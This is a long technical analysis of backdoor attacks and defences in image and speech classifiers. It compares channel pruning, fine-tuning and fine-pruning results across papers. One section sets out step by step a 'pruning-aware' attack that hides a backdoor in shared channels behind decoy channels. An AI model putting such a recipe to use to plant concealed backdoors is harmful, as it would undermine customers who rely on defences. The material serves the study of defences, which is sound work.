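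*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes a small digit-recognition network whose backdoor depended on very few channels in one layer. Deleting two channels in the second convolutional layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 units in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%. The pruning method may have chosen badly in the fully connected layer, or the backdoor signal may have spread from two channels in the convolutional layer to many units in the fully connected one.

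A backdoor's path through a network can be as narrow as one channel per layer. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DFBA that writes such a path directly into a finished network's weights, using one unit in every layer except the output. The networks of Liu and colleagues acquired their backdoors through training on poisoned data, which may or may not produce such a narrow path.

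### Controls that would help

A useful control, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would be to delete the same number of channels at random. Random deletion should weaken the clean signal and the trigger's signal by about the same proportion, so the attack should survive as long as the network works at all. If the attack failed sooner, the amount of pruning would matter more than the choice of quiet channels.

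Zheng and colleagues provide a partial substitute by testing the rule from *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The rule deletes the last-layer channels with the highest peak activations. Attack success stayed above 88% for six of seven attacks. In one case, clean accuracy fell from 94.17% to 86.99% while attack success was still 99.77%. Damaging a network is therefore not enough to remove its backdoor, which makes it more likely that the choice of channels mattered in 2018. The comparison isn't matched for size, because the rule uses a threshold on peak activation instead of deleting a set number of channels.

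Pruning a clean network of the same design would help to estimate how many channels the backdoor uses. Suppose the defender can delete 68 quiet channels from the poisoned layer without harm. If the clean network's layer has 60 such channels, the backdoor probably uses about 8. If it has only 10, the number is closer to 58. The estimate would be rough and would need several networks of each kind, since no two training runs produce the same layer.

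Hu and colleagues found 93% zeros in the last convolutional layer of an ordinary VGG-16. The 2018 networks plausibly had a similarly sparse layer, but this figure wasn't measured on them. Liu and colleagues pruned honestly trained networks as a step in building a different attack, but they give no curve for those networks before poisoning.

The most informative control for the count would be to delete the trigger-only channels and keep the unused ones. After 8 deletions, the sparse layer would lose its backdoor, while the redundant layer would still have 60 working backdoor channels and its attack would succeed every time. Liu and colleagues had the triggers needed for this test but don't report it.

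### More direct counts

Xu and colleagues later ran something close to it on other networks. They measured each channel's trigger-activated change as follows:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(x') \rVert_2$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the output map of channel $k$ for a clean image $x$, $x'$ is the same image with the trigger, and $N$ is the number of images. In a plot of 512 channels near the end of ResNet-18, the values were substantially higher in networks with backdoors than in those without, and some channels stood out from the rest.

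Xu and colleagues then deleted every channel whose trigger-activated change exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a setting that kept clean accuracy high and attack success low. Unused channels have no trigger-activated change, so this procedure doesn't delete them, and the drop in attack success must come from deleting channels that respond to the trigger. This is good evidence that the backdoor channels are separate from those that clean accuracy depends on. It also suggests that the backdoor channels are few, because the paper describes a small number of prominent channels, but it shows them in plots and doesn't state how many channels each successful threshold removed.

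*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* estimates how the trigger changes the network's final internal representation without using the trigger itself. It does this by finding the smallest shift that would give every clean image the attacker's label. Pruning 20% of the channels using this estimate still left an average attack success of 46% over six attacks on CIFAR-10, 35% on a set of German traffic signs and 17% on Tiny-ImageNet. These results would show that the backdoors need more than a fifth of the channels only if the estimates were exact. Because they aren't, some of the remaining attack success may come from pruning the wrong channels.

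A pruning rule from Zheng and colleagues gives a firmer limit. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using a mean and a variance stored during training. If the training data included triggered images, the stored values for a backdoor channel come from both clean and triggered inputs. Zheng and colleagues recalculated the values from 500 clean images and measured how much each channel's stored values differed from the new ones. They deleted the channels whose difference was more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

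By Cantelli's inequality, at most one in ten numbers in any set can be that far above the average, so the rule can't delete more than 10% of a layer, or 51 channels out of 512. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of seven attacks from above 93% to between 0.6% and 7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point in each case. A backdoor with interchangeable channels filling most of every layer, like those in the redundant layer, would have survived. The backdoor must therefore have depended on few enough channels in at least one layer for the rule to remove it there, or the cuts in several layers must have added up. This is stronger evidence that few channels carry the backdoor than anything in the 2018 pruning curves, although it comes from a different network.

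### What the 5% figure counts

Wu and Wang reached a similarly small share by looking for channels that are easy to provoke. They changed each channel's output from $\phi(wx+b)$ to

$$\phi\big((1+\delta)wx + (1+\xi)b\big),$$

with $\delta$ and $\xi$ limited to a small range, and searched for the values that caused the most errors on clean images. (With batch normalisation, they changed its scale and shift instead.) In networks with backdoors, most of the resulting errors gave the attacker's label even though no trigger was present. An honest network made fewer errors, and its errors favoured a different class.

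They then trained a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each channel, so that the network would classify clean images correctly both with and without these disturbances. They deleted channels whose mask value fell below 0.2. In a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger, attack success became low once they had deleted more than 5% (about 240) of the network's 4,810 channels. They also reported exact channel counts for an attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image. The limit in the table is the largest allowed size of $\delta$ and $\xi$, and rows with the same limit differ in how many steps the search took.

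| Channels deleted | Share of network | Limit | Attack success left | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 3.3% | 0.1 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 188 | 3.9% | 0.1 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 233 | 4.8% | 0.4 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 235 | 4.9% | 0.1 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 239 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 259 | 5.4% | 0.1 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 281 | 5.8% | 0.4 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 296 | 6.2% | 0.4 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

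Deleting 296 channels left far more of the attack intact than deleting 233. The larger set must therefore have left out some important backdoor channels and included channels that didn't need to be deleted to stop the attack. Wu and Wang suspect that some channels are sensitive for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Deleting the 233 channels was enough to stop the attack, but a smaller, better-chosen set might also have worked.

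The 5% is a share of all the channels in the network, while the 68–82% is a share of one layer, so comparing them doesn't show that the newer method found a backdoor some fifteen times smaller. If all 240 channels were in a single layer of 512, they would make up 47% of it.

### Are these the dormant channels?

None of these three methods chooses channels by their activation on clean images. Xu and colleagues measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a channel that the trigger silences can score as high as one that it activates. The batch-normalisation rule selects channels by the mismatch between two sets of statistics, whatever their level. Wu and Wang do mention dormancy when they explain that their method works because a small change to the weights can make a nearly silent backdoor channel respond to clean images. But they assume this dormancy, following Liu and colleagues,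 and don't measure it.

*Robust Backdoor Removal* compares the two properties more directly by checking how far the channels chosen by existing defences, including fine-pruning, overlap with those that have the largest trigger-activated change. It reports that the match is often poor. A poor match among the quietest channels may only mean that the layer has many unused channels, so it doesn't necessarily count against the claim that backdoor channels are quiet. In the sparse layer, for example, the 8 quietest channels are all unused, so none of them is among the 8 that respond to the trigger, even though those 8 are nearly silent on clean images.

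A better test would plot each channel's average activation on clean images against how much the trigger changes that activation. Xu and colleagues plot only the change. Liu and colleagues come closer with two activation maps for the face network, in which the channels that stand out on triggered images are dormant on clean ones. For that network, the maps are better evidence than the pruning curve that the channels responding to the trigger are quiet on clean images, but Liu and colleagues don't say how many of these channels there are.

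## Can a trigger share the channels that clean images use?

In the ordinary face network, the trigger activated channels that clean images left dormant. Liu and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could make the trigger work through channels that clean images already use. They built this kind of backdoor in all three networks, using a method they call a pruning-aware attack. Pruning dormant channels no longer removed the backdoor without ruining the network.

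### Building the backdoor

The attacker is the outside training company, which can't deliver a network with fewer channels because the customer chose the design.

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete dormant channels from it. The attacker decides how many.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If clean accuracy or attack success is too low, restore one channel and train again, until both are satisfactory.
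4. Put the other deleted channels back with their old weights, and lower their biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

In step 3, the network has to learn the trigger with the channels it needs for clean inputs, because it has few others.

The restored channels need lower biases because training on poisoned data can change the earlier layers, which changes the input to these channels. Without the lower biases, a restored channel might start responding to clean images and disrupt a network that was trained without it.

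The restored channels act as decoys. The defender deletes them first, which changes neither clean accuracy nor attack success, and she stops when she reaches the channels that clean images need. Inspecting the decoys wouldn't help her much either. Liu and colleagues point out that the decoys have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, where they would also be dormant. Their biases are lower than in that network, but she would need a copy of it to notice.

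### Where the activity went

About 84% of the last-layer channels in the resulting face network were dormant on both clean and triggered images, a larger share than after the ordinary attack. Both kinds of image activated the same remaining channels. The pattern was similar in the other two networks, where 3% of the layer's channels were active for traffic signs and 15% for spoken digits.

In layers of 256 channels, those shares are about 8 and 38 channels. If the face network's layer had 60 channels, about 10 were active. The figure for signs is very low, but the sign network only had to tell three kinds of sign apart.

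The maps are direct evidence that these backdoors don't rely on dormant channels. They are weaker evidence that the backdoors aren't separate from face recognition, because clean and triggered images can activate the same ten channels even if some of those channels serve only one purpose. Perhaps eight identify faces, while the other two respond to every image but affect the answer only when the sunglasses appear. The pruning results make this less likely.

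### Pruning the shared backdoor

| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Success reaches 0% within a 4% loss of clean accuracy | Success falls only once clean accuracy is below 23% |
| Spoken digits | Reaching 13% success costs 4% of clean accuracy | Reaching 13% success costs 55% of clean accuracy |
| Traffic signs | Success falls to 35% within a 4% loss of clean accuracy | Success stays high while clean accuracy falls |

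For faces, pruning reduced accuracy on clean images before it damaged the backdoor, the reverse of the order in the ordinary attack. A face-recognition network with 23% accuracy is useless to the customer, but it is far better than guessing among 1,283 people, which would be right less than 0.1% of the time. If clean accuracy was anywhere near 23% when the attack began to fail, the few remaining channels were carrying both the backdoor and a good deal of information about faces.

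In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success both declined gradually, as expected if the same channels supported both. If some busy channels had served only the trigger, deleting one should have lowered attack success without affecting clean accuracy. Attack success fell proportionally more, though. If the 55% drop in clean accuracy is in percentage points, clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 44%, a loss of just over half, while attack success fell from 78% to 13%, a loss of five-sixths. Some of the shared channels may have mattered more to the backdoor than to recognizing digits, or the attack may have needed a stronger signal to succeed.

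For signs, Liu and colleagues give no numbers beyond the plotted curve. The untargeted formula may have exaggerated what was left of the ordinary attack, but it is less of a problem here. If pruning had removed the backdoor and merely damaged the network, the network would have read signs about equally badly with and without a Post-it note. The ratio of the two accuracies would then have been close to one and the attack success rate close to zero. A rate that stays high means that the notes were still causing many errors beyond those caused by pruning.

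Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, similarly report that pruning eliminated a concealed backdoor only when clean accuracy had fallen to 20%.

### What the attacker pays

Before any pruning by the defender, the pruning-aware networks performed almost as well as the ordinary backdoored ones on two of the three tasks.

| | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, pruning-aware |
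|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 89.9% |

The main drawback was on traffic signs, where attack success fell from 99% to 90%. In terms of accuracy, the pruning-aware network correctly read about 8% of signs with notes. Clean accuracy on signs was also 2.9 points lower with the pruning-aware attack, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the same for both attacks. The difference could matter to an attacker whose contract specifies a minimum accuracy.

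The sign network also had the fewest active channels, so it may have lost performance because the attacker pruned too many. Step 3 lets the attacker restore channels until the results are good enough, but Liu and colleagues don't report how performance changes with the number restored. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether sharing channels itself reduces performance or whether 3% of the layer was too little.

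The attacker also needs at least two rounds of training, and fine-tuning weakened the resulting backdoor in all three networks.

### How one channel can do both jobs

Liu and colleagues say their shared backdoors may have worked through the strength of a channel's response or by suppressing channels, but they don't test which.

To see how strength could work, suppose one channel has an output $a$ of about 1 for speed-limit signs and 3 for stop signs, and the trigger raises it to 10 on either. The network scores "speed limit" as 0, "stop" as $a-2$ and "warning" as $2a-8$, and gives the label with the highest score. (Other channels, not included here, identify real warning signs.)

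| Input | $a$ | Speed limit | Stop | Warning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Stop |
| Either sign with trigger | 10 | 0 | 8 | 12 | Warning |
| Any of these, channel deleted | 0 | 0 | −2 | −8 | Speed limit |

A single channel distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs and also carries the backdoor. Deleting it stops the attack, but the network then classifies every stop sign as a speed-limit sign. No ranking of channels lets pruning remove the backdoor without causing this error, because both functions depend on the same channel.

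A trigger can instead suppress a channel that clean images use. Suppose another channel outputs 4 on stop signs, the score for "stop" equals that output, and the score for "warning" is fixed at 2. A clean stop sign gets the right label by 4 to 2. If the trigger pushes the channel's weighted sum below its threshold, the output becomes zero and "warning" wins by 2 to 0. Pruning the channel also sets its output to zero, so every stop sign is then labeled "warning", with or without the trigger. The sign network's backdoor kept a high success rate as clean accuracy fell. A suppression backdoor would do this, but so would a strength-based backdoor in the most active channels.

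*MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, offers a simple argument for why a trigger might have both effects. Consider a linear classifier that scores each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose it gives the correct class $s$ a lead of at least $\tau$ over the attacker's class $t$ on a clean image $x$, and gives $t$ a lead of at least $\tau$ once the trigger $v$ is added:

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau.$$

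Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to overturn the correct class's lead and build an equal one for the attacker's class, by raising the attacker's class score, lowering the correct class's score, or both. *MM-BD* also reports an example from a network with a one-pixel trigger and "deer" as the attacker's class. Inputs optimised to favour "deer" produced much lower scores for the other classes than they did in a clean network. This is only indirect evidence that triggers suppress channels, because a strongly activated channel with negative weights for the other classes would also lower their scores.

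*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives more evidence that triggers work through the strength of a response. In networks with a range of backdoors, Cheng and colleagues selected the 1% of units in one layer that mattered most for triggered images, and found them far more active on those images than on clean ones. They then limited how strongly each unit could respond, without deleting any. Each limit started at four standard deviations above the unit's mean on clean images, and they tightened the limits as far as they could while aiming to lose no more than 2% of clean accuracy. Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.39% to 3.20% and clean accuracy from 94.26% to 91.77%.

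In the example above, a limit of 4 would have a similar effect. The triggered signs would score 0, 2 and 0, so the network would no longer call them warning signs, and it could still tell clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs. (It would call a triggered speed-limit sign a stop sign, an error that attack success doesn't count.)

This shows that most of those backdoors depended on unusually strong responses somewhere in the network, but not that clean images also used the units responsible. The limit for a unit that clean images never activate could be close to zero, which amounts to deleting it, so the method should also work on separate backdoor channels. Cheng and colleagues designed it for units that both clean images and the trigger use, but the averages don't show how many of those there were.

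A backdoor doesn't need strong responses either. When *MM-BD* applied similar limits, attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.8% for a small patch but stayed above 99% for a faint chessboard pattern covering the whole image. According to the paper, this is because the chessboard changes many channels by a moderate amount each. A backdoor could therefore share busy channels without pushing any of them far outside its normal range.

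### What sharing means for the three claims

The pruning-aware attack shows that a backdoor can use channels that are active on clean images. Under the spare-capacity argument, the backdoor was expected to use the channels that clean images leave idle. Liu and colleagues deleted those channels before introducing the trigger, and the network still learned the backdoor. The remaining channels must have had spare capacity too. Manoj and Blum's example of functions on an interval is similar, because it has spare capacity even though the data leave no direction idle.

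The claim that backdoors use few channels still holds, and in one respect the attack supports it better than the original experiment did. In the pruning-aware networks, channels that are dormant on both clean and triggered images can't carry the trigger's signal, so the number of active channels is an upper limit on how many the backdoor uses. The original pruning curves couldn't provide this limit. The backdoor used at most about 3% of the layer's channels for signs, 15% for digits and 16% for faces.

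The attacker chose these limits, however. Step 2 sets how many channels are available in step 3, and the clean task has to fit into the same small set. The percentages therefore show that a backdoor can work with very few channels, not that training would use so few if more were available. A backdoor also does not need to use few channels to be concealed. The concealed backdoor that Xu and colleagues tested was spread over more channels than ordinary backdoors, and deleting the channels most sensitive to the trigger lowered clean accuracy.

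### Does a deliberately built case count?

This evidence is arguably of little relevance to ordinary backdoors, because Liu and colleagues removed the idle channels before the network saw the trigger, so the backdoor had to use the busy ones. When they left the idle channels in place, the trigger activated them, at least in the face network's maps. Many real attackers also couldn't carry out this attack, because someone who can only add poisoned images to a training set can't delete channels partway through training or lower biases afterwards.

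The reply is correct that the experiment can show only that sharing is possible, not how often it happens. But that possibility is enough to undermine the defence in the situation it was designed for, where a customer outsources the whole training job to a company she doesn't trust. She can't assume that the company left the backdoor in channels that are easy to remove.

Sharing could also arise under less contrived conditions. Engineers often prune networks to reduce the computation they need, as Hu and colleagues did, and then retrain them. If someone poisoned the retraining data, the network would be trained on the trigger after many of its idle channels had been removed. This resembles steps 2 and 3 of the pruning-aware attack, but without anyone intending to hide the backdoor.

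Ordinary poisoned networks also provide some direct evidence of sharing. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted filters one at a time in ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including the *BadNets* patch and a pattern blended into the image. They measured how much each deletion raised the network's loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Some deletions raised both losses, so those filters contributed to both tasks.

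This test measures how each channel affects the network's answer, while the 2018 maps show only whether the channel is active. But its plots divide filters at zero, so a filter with a tiny effect on each loss appears on the same side as one that is vital to both. Li and colleagues don't say how much of the backdoor depends on the shared filters. A network could have many filters that contribute slightly to both tasks and still lose its backdoor when a defender deletes a few that only the backdoor uses.

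A more recent example is *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which attacked spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker altered only training data and left the labels correct, and pruning the least active units until clean accuracy had fallen by four points didn't remove the backdoor. The paper's explanation is that poisoning doesn't change the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with units that clean samples already use. That can't be true in general, because the ordinary attacks of 2018 also used poisoned data, and pruning could weaken or remove their backdoors. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that sharing requires an attacker who controls training. Veldanda and Garg found another when they trained the sunglasses backdoor with different settings, and clean faces also activated the backdoor channels.

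## What does fine-tuning reveal about where the backdoor sits?

Fine-tuning, which trains the received network a little further on a small set of clean data, offers a second test of dormancy. If a backdoor's channels are inactive on every clean input, fine-tuning can't change them, and the backdoor should survive. Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning as a defence on the same three networks and used this argument to explain why it often failed. The argument fits their traffic-sign result well and their speech result partly, but it doesn't fit their face result.

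### Why clean training should miss a silent channel

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the network's error on the training data) changes with that weight. A weight with zero gradient therefore does not change.

Take a single channel with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$. At position $p$ of a clean image, its input is $x_p$, its total is $z_p = w \cdot x_p + b$, and its output is $a_p = \phi(z_p)$. A unit in the next layer receives $v\,a_p$, where $v$ is the channel's outgoing weight. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what that unit receives, the chain rule gives

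$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_p g_p\,a_p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_p g_p\,v\,\phi'(z_p)\,x_p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_p g_p\,v\,\phi'(z_p),$$

with each sum running over all positions and all clean images. If $z_p$ is always negative, every $a_p$ is zero, so the first sum is zero. The ReLU is flat below zero, so every $\phi'(z_p)$ is zero too, and the other two sums vanish. Clean training therefore leaves the channel's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias as they were.

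Suppose a channel's bias is −2 and a clean image never produces a weighted sum above 1.5. A tiny change to any incoming weight still leaves the total below zero, so the output and the loss don't change. If the trigger produces a weighted sum of 5, the channel outputs 3, and with an outgoing weight of 4 it adds 12 points to the score for the attacker's label. It will still add 12 points after any amount of clean training, provided its input stays the same.

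*Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient*, a set of university course notes, describes a known problem in ordinary training called dying ReLU, in which a unit whose weighted input is negative on every training example gets no gradient and can't recover. A silent backdoor channel is dead in this sense only when the training data lacks the trigger. A single triggered image with its correct label could produce a gradient for it.

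### What weakens the argument

Liu and colleagues first make the stricter claim that gradient descent updates only neurons that at least one input activates, but later write that the gradients are "close to 0". This weaker claim doesn't follow from low average activation. If a channel outputs 0.01 at some position, the gradient of its outgoing weight is small there because $a_p$ is small. But $\phi'(z_p)$ is 1 for any positive total, so the incoming weights receive as much gradient as they would if the channel had output 10, other things being equal. A channel that is always slightly active can therefore change as fast as a highly active one.

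Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also shrinks the weights of silent channels, but probably too slowly to matter here. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, a thousand steps would shrink a weight by about 0.5%.

Batch normalisation could matter more. It usually comes just before the ReLU, and during training it recentres each channel's totals using the current batch. If a channel's clean totals all lie between −3 and −1, recentring could push some of them above zero, depending on a learned shift, and the channel would then receive gradients. Fine-tuning on clean data also updates the stored mean and variance, which can change a channel's response to the trigger even if its weights stay fixed. These effects are more relevant to later experiments on ResNets than to the 2018 ones, because the layers Liu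 and colleagues list for AlexNet include no batch normalisation and the original DeepID design predates it.

Finally, fine-tuning can stop an attack by changing other parts of the network. With new weights in earlier layers, the trigger may no longer push the channel over its threshold. Or the channel may respond exactly as before, but too weakly to change the prediction. For example, a trigger that shifts the scores by 12 points can overturn a 10-point lead for the correct label, but the attack fails if fine-tuning raises that lead to 13.

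### The prediction against the results

Liu and colleagues started from the attacker's weights and trained on clean data until the network stopped improving, which took a few minutes on high-end graphics processors. They recommend a smaller learning rate than when training from scratch, because the final weights should be close to the attacker's.

| Ordinary attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Attack success before | Attack success after fine-tuning |
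|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 99.0% | 77.0% | 43.5% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 85.7% | 99.1% | 92.1% |

The sign network behaved almost as the argument predicts. Converted back to accuracy, it read about 1% of signs with Post-it notes correctly before fine-tuning and about 7% afterwards. In the speech network, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success by a little under half. That drop is too large to explain if training left the backdoor channels unchanged, unless other parts of the network changed.

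Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, although this backdoor should have survived fine-tuning best. Its activation maps show channels that respond to the sunglasses and are dormant on clean faces, and pruning alone also removed it completely. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning "does not always work" on ordinary backdoors, but their explanation for the failures implies that it should have failed on faces too.

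### Why might the face backdoor have disappeared?

The face channels may have fired on a few clean images and still averaged close to zero. For example, some people in the YouTube collection may have worn ordinary sunglasses. If those images partly activated the trigger's channels, fine-tuning on their correct labels would have produced a gradient directly opposed to the backdoor. This is speculation, but it would reconcile the maps with the result.

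Another possibility is that the channels survived and later layers stopped acting on them. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they froze every convolutional channel and retrained only the final linear layer, which turns the channels' outputs into label scores. When 10% of the training data was poisoned (5% for one of the four attacks), attack success fell below 5% for all four, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 points. Because the channels were frozen, they must have responded to the trigger exactly as before. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a patch backdoor still had a 100% success rate after the same retraining.

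Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the network's internal representations of clean and triggered images lie. At high poisoning rates the triggered images form a separate cluster, and at low rates they mix with clean images of the attacker's class. The 2018 face network was on the favourable side of this divide, since sunglasses images made up 12–14% of its training set, depending on whether they replaced clean images or joined them. But the poisoning rate can't explain all three 2018 results. Half of the sign network's training images carried the trigger, and its backdoor resisted fine-tuning the most. (The sign attack also used random wrong labels, so it may not be comparable.)

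Later work suggests that a backdoor often survives a defence even when attack success is low afterwards. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that the channels most affected by the trigger still responded to triggered images much as they had before the defence, even when attack success was near zero. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that the backdoor's features could remain despite low attack success.

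The training settings may also have made the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate when fine-tuning networks with backdoors. At 0.0001 the attack still worked after 100 epochs (passes through the data), at 0.001 it faded gradually, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. The learning rate only scales gradients, so clean data must have been producing nonzero gradients in weights that affected those backdoors. The attacker's settings matter too. When Veldanda and Garg trained the sunglasses backdoor differently, it kept 95.97% attack success even after both pruning and fine-tuning.

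For faces, the most likely explanation seems to be that fine-tuning changed later layers so that they override the signal from the dormant channels. This doesn't require the dormant channels themselves to change, and it is consistent with both the maps and the pruning result. Liu and colleagues could have tested it by running faces with the trigger through the fine-tuned network and checking whether the same conv3 channels still fired. They report only accuracy and attack success, which would be the same whether or not those channels changed.

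### Fine-tuning backdoors in shared channels

The pruning-aware attack forces the trigger into channels that clean inputs also activate. Fine-tuning can therefore update these channels, and Liu and colleagues argue that this eliminates the backdoor. If so, fine-tuning should work better against this attack than against ordinary backdoors.

| Attack success | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Pruning-aware, before | Pruning-aware, fine-tuned |
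|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign results match the prediction. The face scores leave no room for a difference, and in the speech network fine-tuning worked slightly worse on the shared backdoor. This isn't very surprising, because fine-tuning can change a weight without weakening the backdoor. Training on clean data only rewards correct answers on clean inputs, so a channel can get better at telling digits apart and still respond strongly to the noise pattern.

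Even in the sign result, some of the extra damage to the backdoor may have come from larger weight changes, regardless of which channels carried the trigger. The pruning-aware sign network started out less accurate than the ordinary one, and fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 82.0% to 87.2%, while the ordinary one gained 0.8 points. The pruning-aware network had more left to learn from clean images, so its weights probably moved further.

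### Combining the two steps

Fine-pruning deletes dormant channels and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Liu and colleagues reasoned that pruning would remove ordinary backdoors and fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy. Against the pruning-aware attack, they expected pruning to remove only the decoy channels and fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

| | Ordinary: clean accuracy | Ordinary: attack success | Pruning-aware: clean accuracy | Pruning-aware: attack success |
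|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 0% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 98.8% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 87.3% | 28.8% | 87.4% | 36.6% |

Pruning followed by fine-tuning is clearly a better defence than either step alone. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, and it rose by several points for signs. For ordinary backdoors in the speech and sign networks, pruning seems to account for most of the drop in attack success, since it alone cut the rate to 13% and 35% respectively.

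The pruning-aware speech result is harder to attribute to either step. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%, but fine-pruning reduced it to zero. If pruning had removed only decoys, it should have made almost no difference, because deleting inactive channels doesn't change the gradients that fine-tuning applies to the remaining weights. Perhaps the defender also deleted some shared channels, or perhaps fine-tuning alone activated some of the decoys. Either way, the division of labour that Liu and colleagues describe can't fully explain the result.

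They also compare the defences as a game between attacker and defender. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker's is the negative of that. For the speech network, this gives:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

For example, the top-left entry is 0.990 − 0.435. Fine-pruning gives the defender a higher utility against both attacks, so she should choose it even if she doesn't know which one she faces. The same calculation favours fine-pruning for signs, but the two defences are nearly tied for faces.

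Liu and colleagues support this by claiming that an attacker who knew the defender would only fine-tune would do best with the ordinary attack. That is true for signs but not for speech, where the defender's utility is 0.555 under the ordinary attack and only 0.468 under the other. The recommendation to use fine-pruning doesn't depend on this claim. Neither the recommendation nor the speech table is evidence about where the backdoor is, because utility depends only on the network's final scores.

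### Do backdoor channels get smaller gradients?

A 2023 fine-tuning experiment seems at first to confirm the 2018 explanation. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues took a PreAct-ResNet18 network whose trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture, and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They compared the overall weight size of each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, and found that backdoor-related channels had barely changed.

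But Zhu and colleagues identified those channels by ranking them on trigger-activated change, not by checking which were inactive on clean images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. A high value shows that a channel is sensitive to the trigger, but not whether it is inactive on clean images.

The other channels barely changed either. Zhu and colleagues measured gradients on a batch of 256 clean images and found them very small throughout the layer, with no significant difference between trigger-sensitive channels and the others. They attribute this to the network already fitting the clean data well. In the formulas above, a good fit makes $g_p$ small for every channel, whereas dormancy would make $a_p$ and $\phi'(z_p)$ zero for the backdoor channels in particular. If the trigger-sensitive channels had been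 strictly dormant, their gradients should have been smaller than the rest.

Before each update, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The shift for a weight $w_i$ is proportional to $w_i^2$ times its own gradient, so a weight with zero gradient isn't shifted. Yet the channels most sensitive to the trigger changed the most, and average attack success over ten attacks fell to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning. Shifts in earlier layers might have activated some silent channels, but the simpler explanation is that clean images were already producing gradients in many of the trigger-sensitive channels. These networks use batch normalisation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the networks of 2018.

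### How to read a fine-pruning score

Zhu and colleagues also tested pruning and fine-tuning separately. For a patch trigger, attack success was 97.22% after pruning alone, 1.70% after fine-tuning alone, and 0.84% after both. Pruning alone had no measurable effect on this attack, so the low combined figure is not evidence that pruning found the backdoor. For the blended trigger, neither step was enough alone (99.31% after pruning and 82.22% after fine-tuning), but together they reduced attack success to 8.32%.

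A fine-pruning score alone doesn't show where a backdoor sits, because pruning, fine-tuning, or the combination of the two may have removed it. Evidence about dormant channels has to come from the score after pruning and before any retraining. *Temporal Poisoning* reports its pruning results without fine-tuning.

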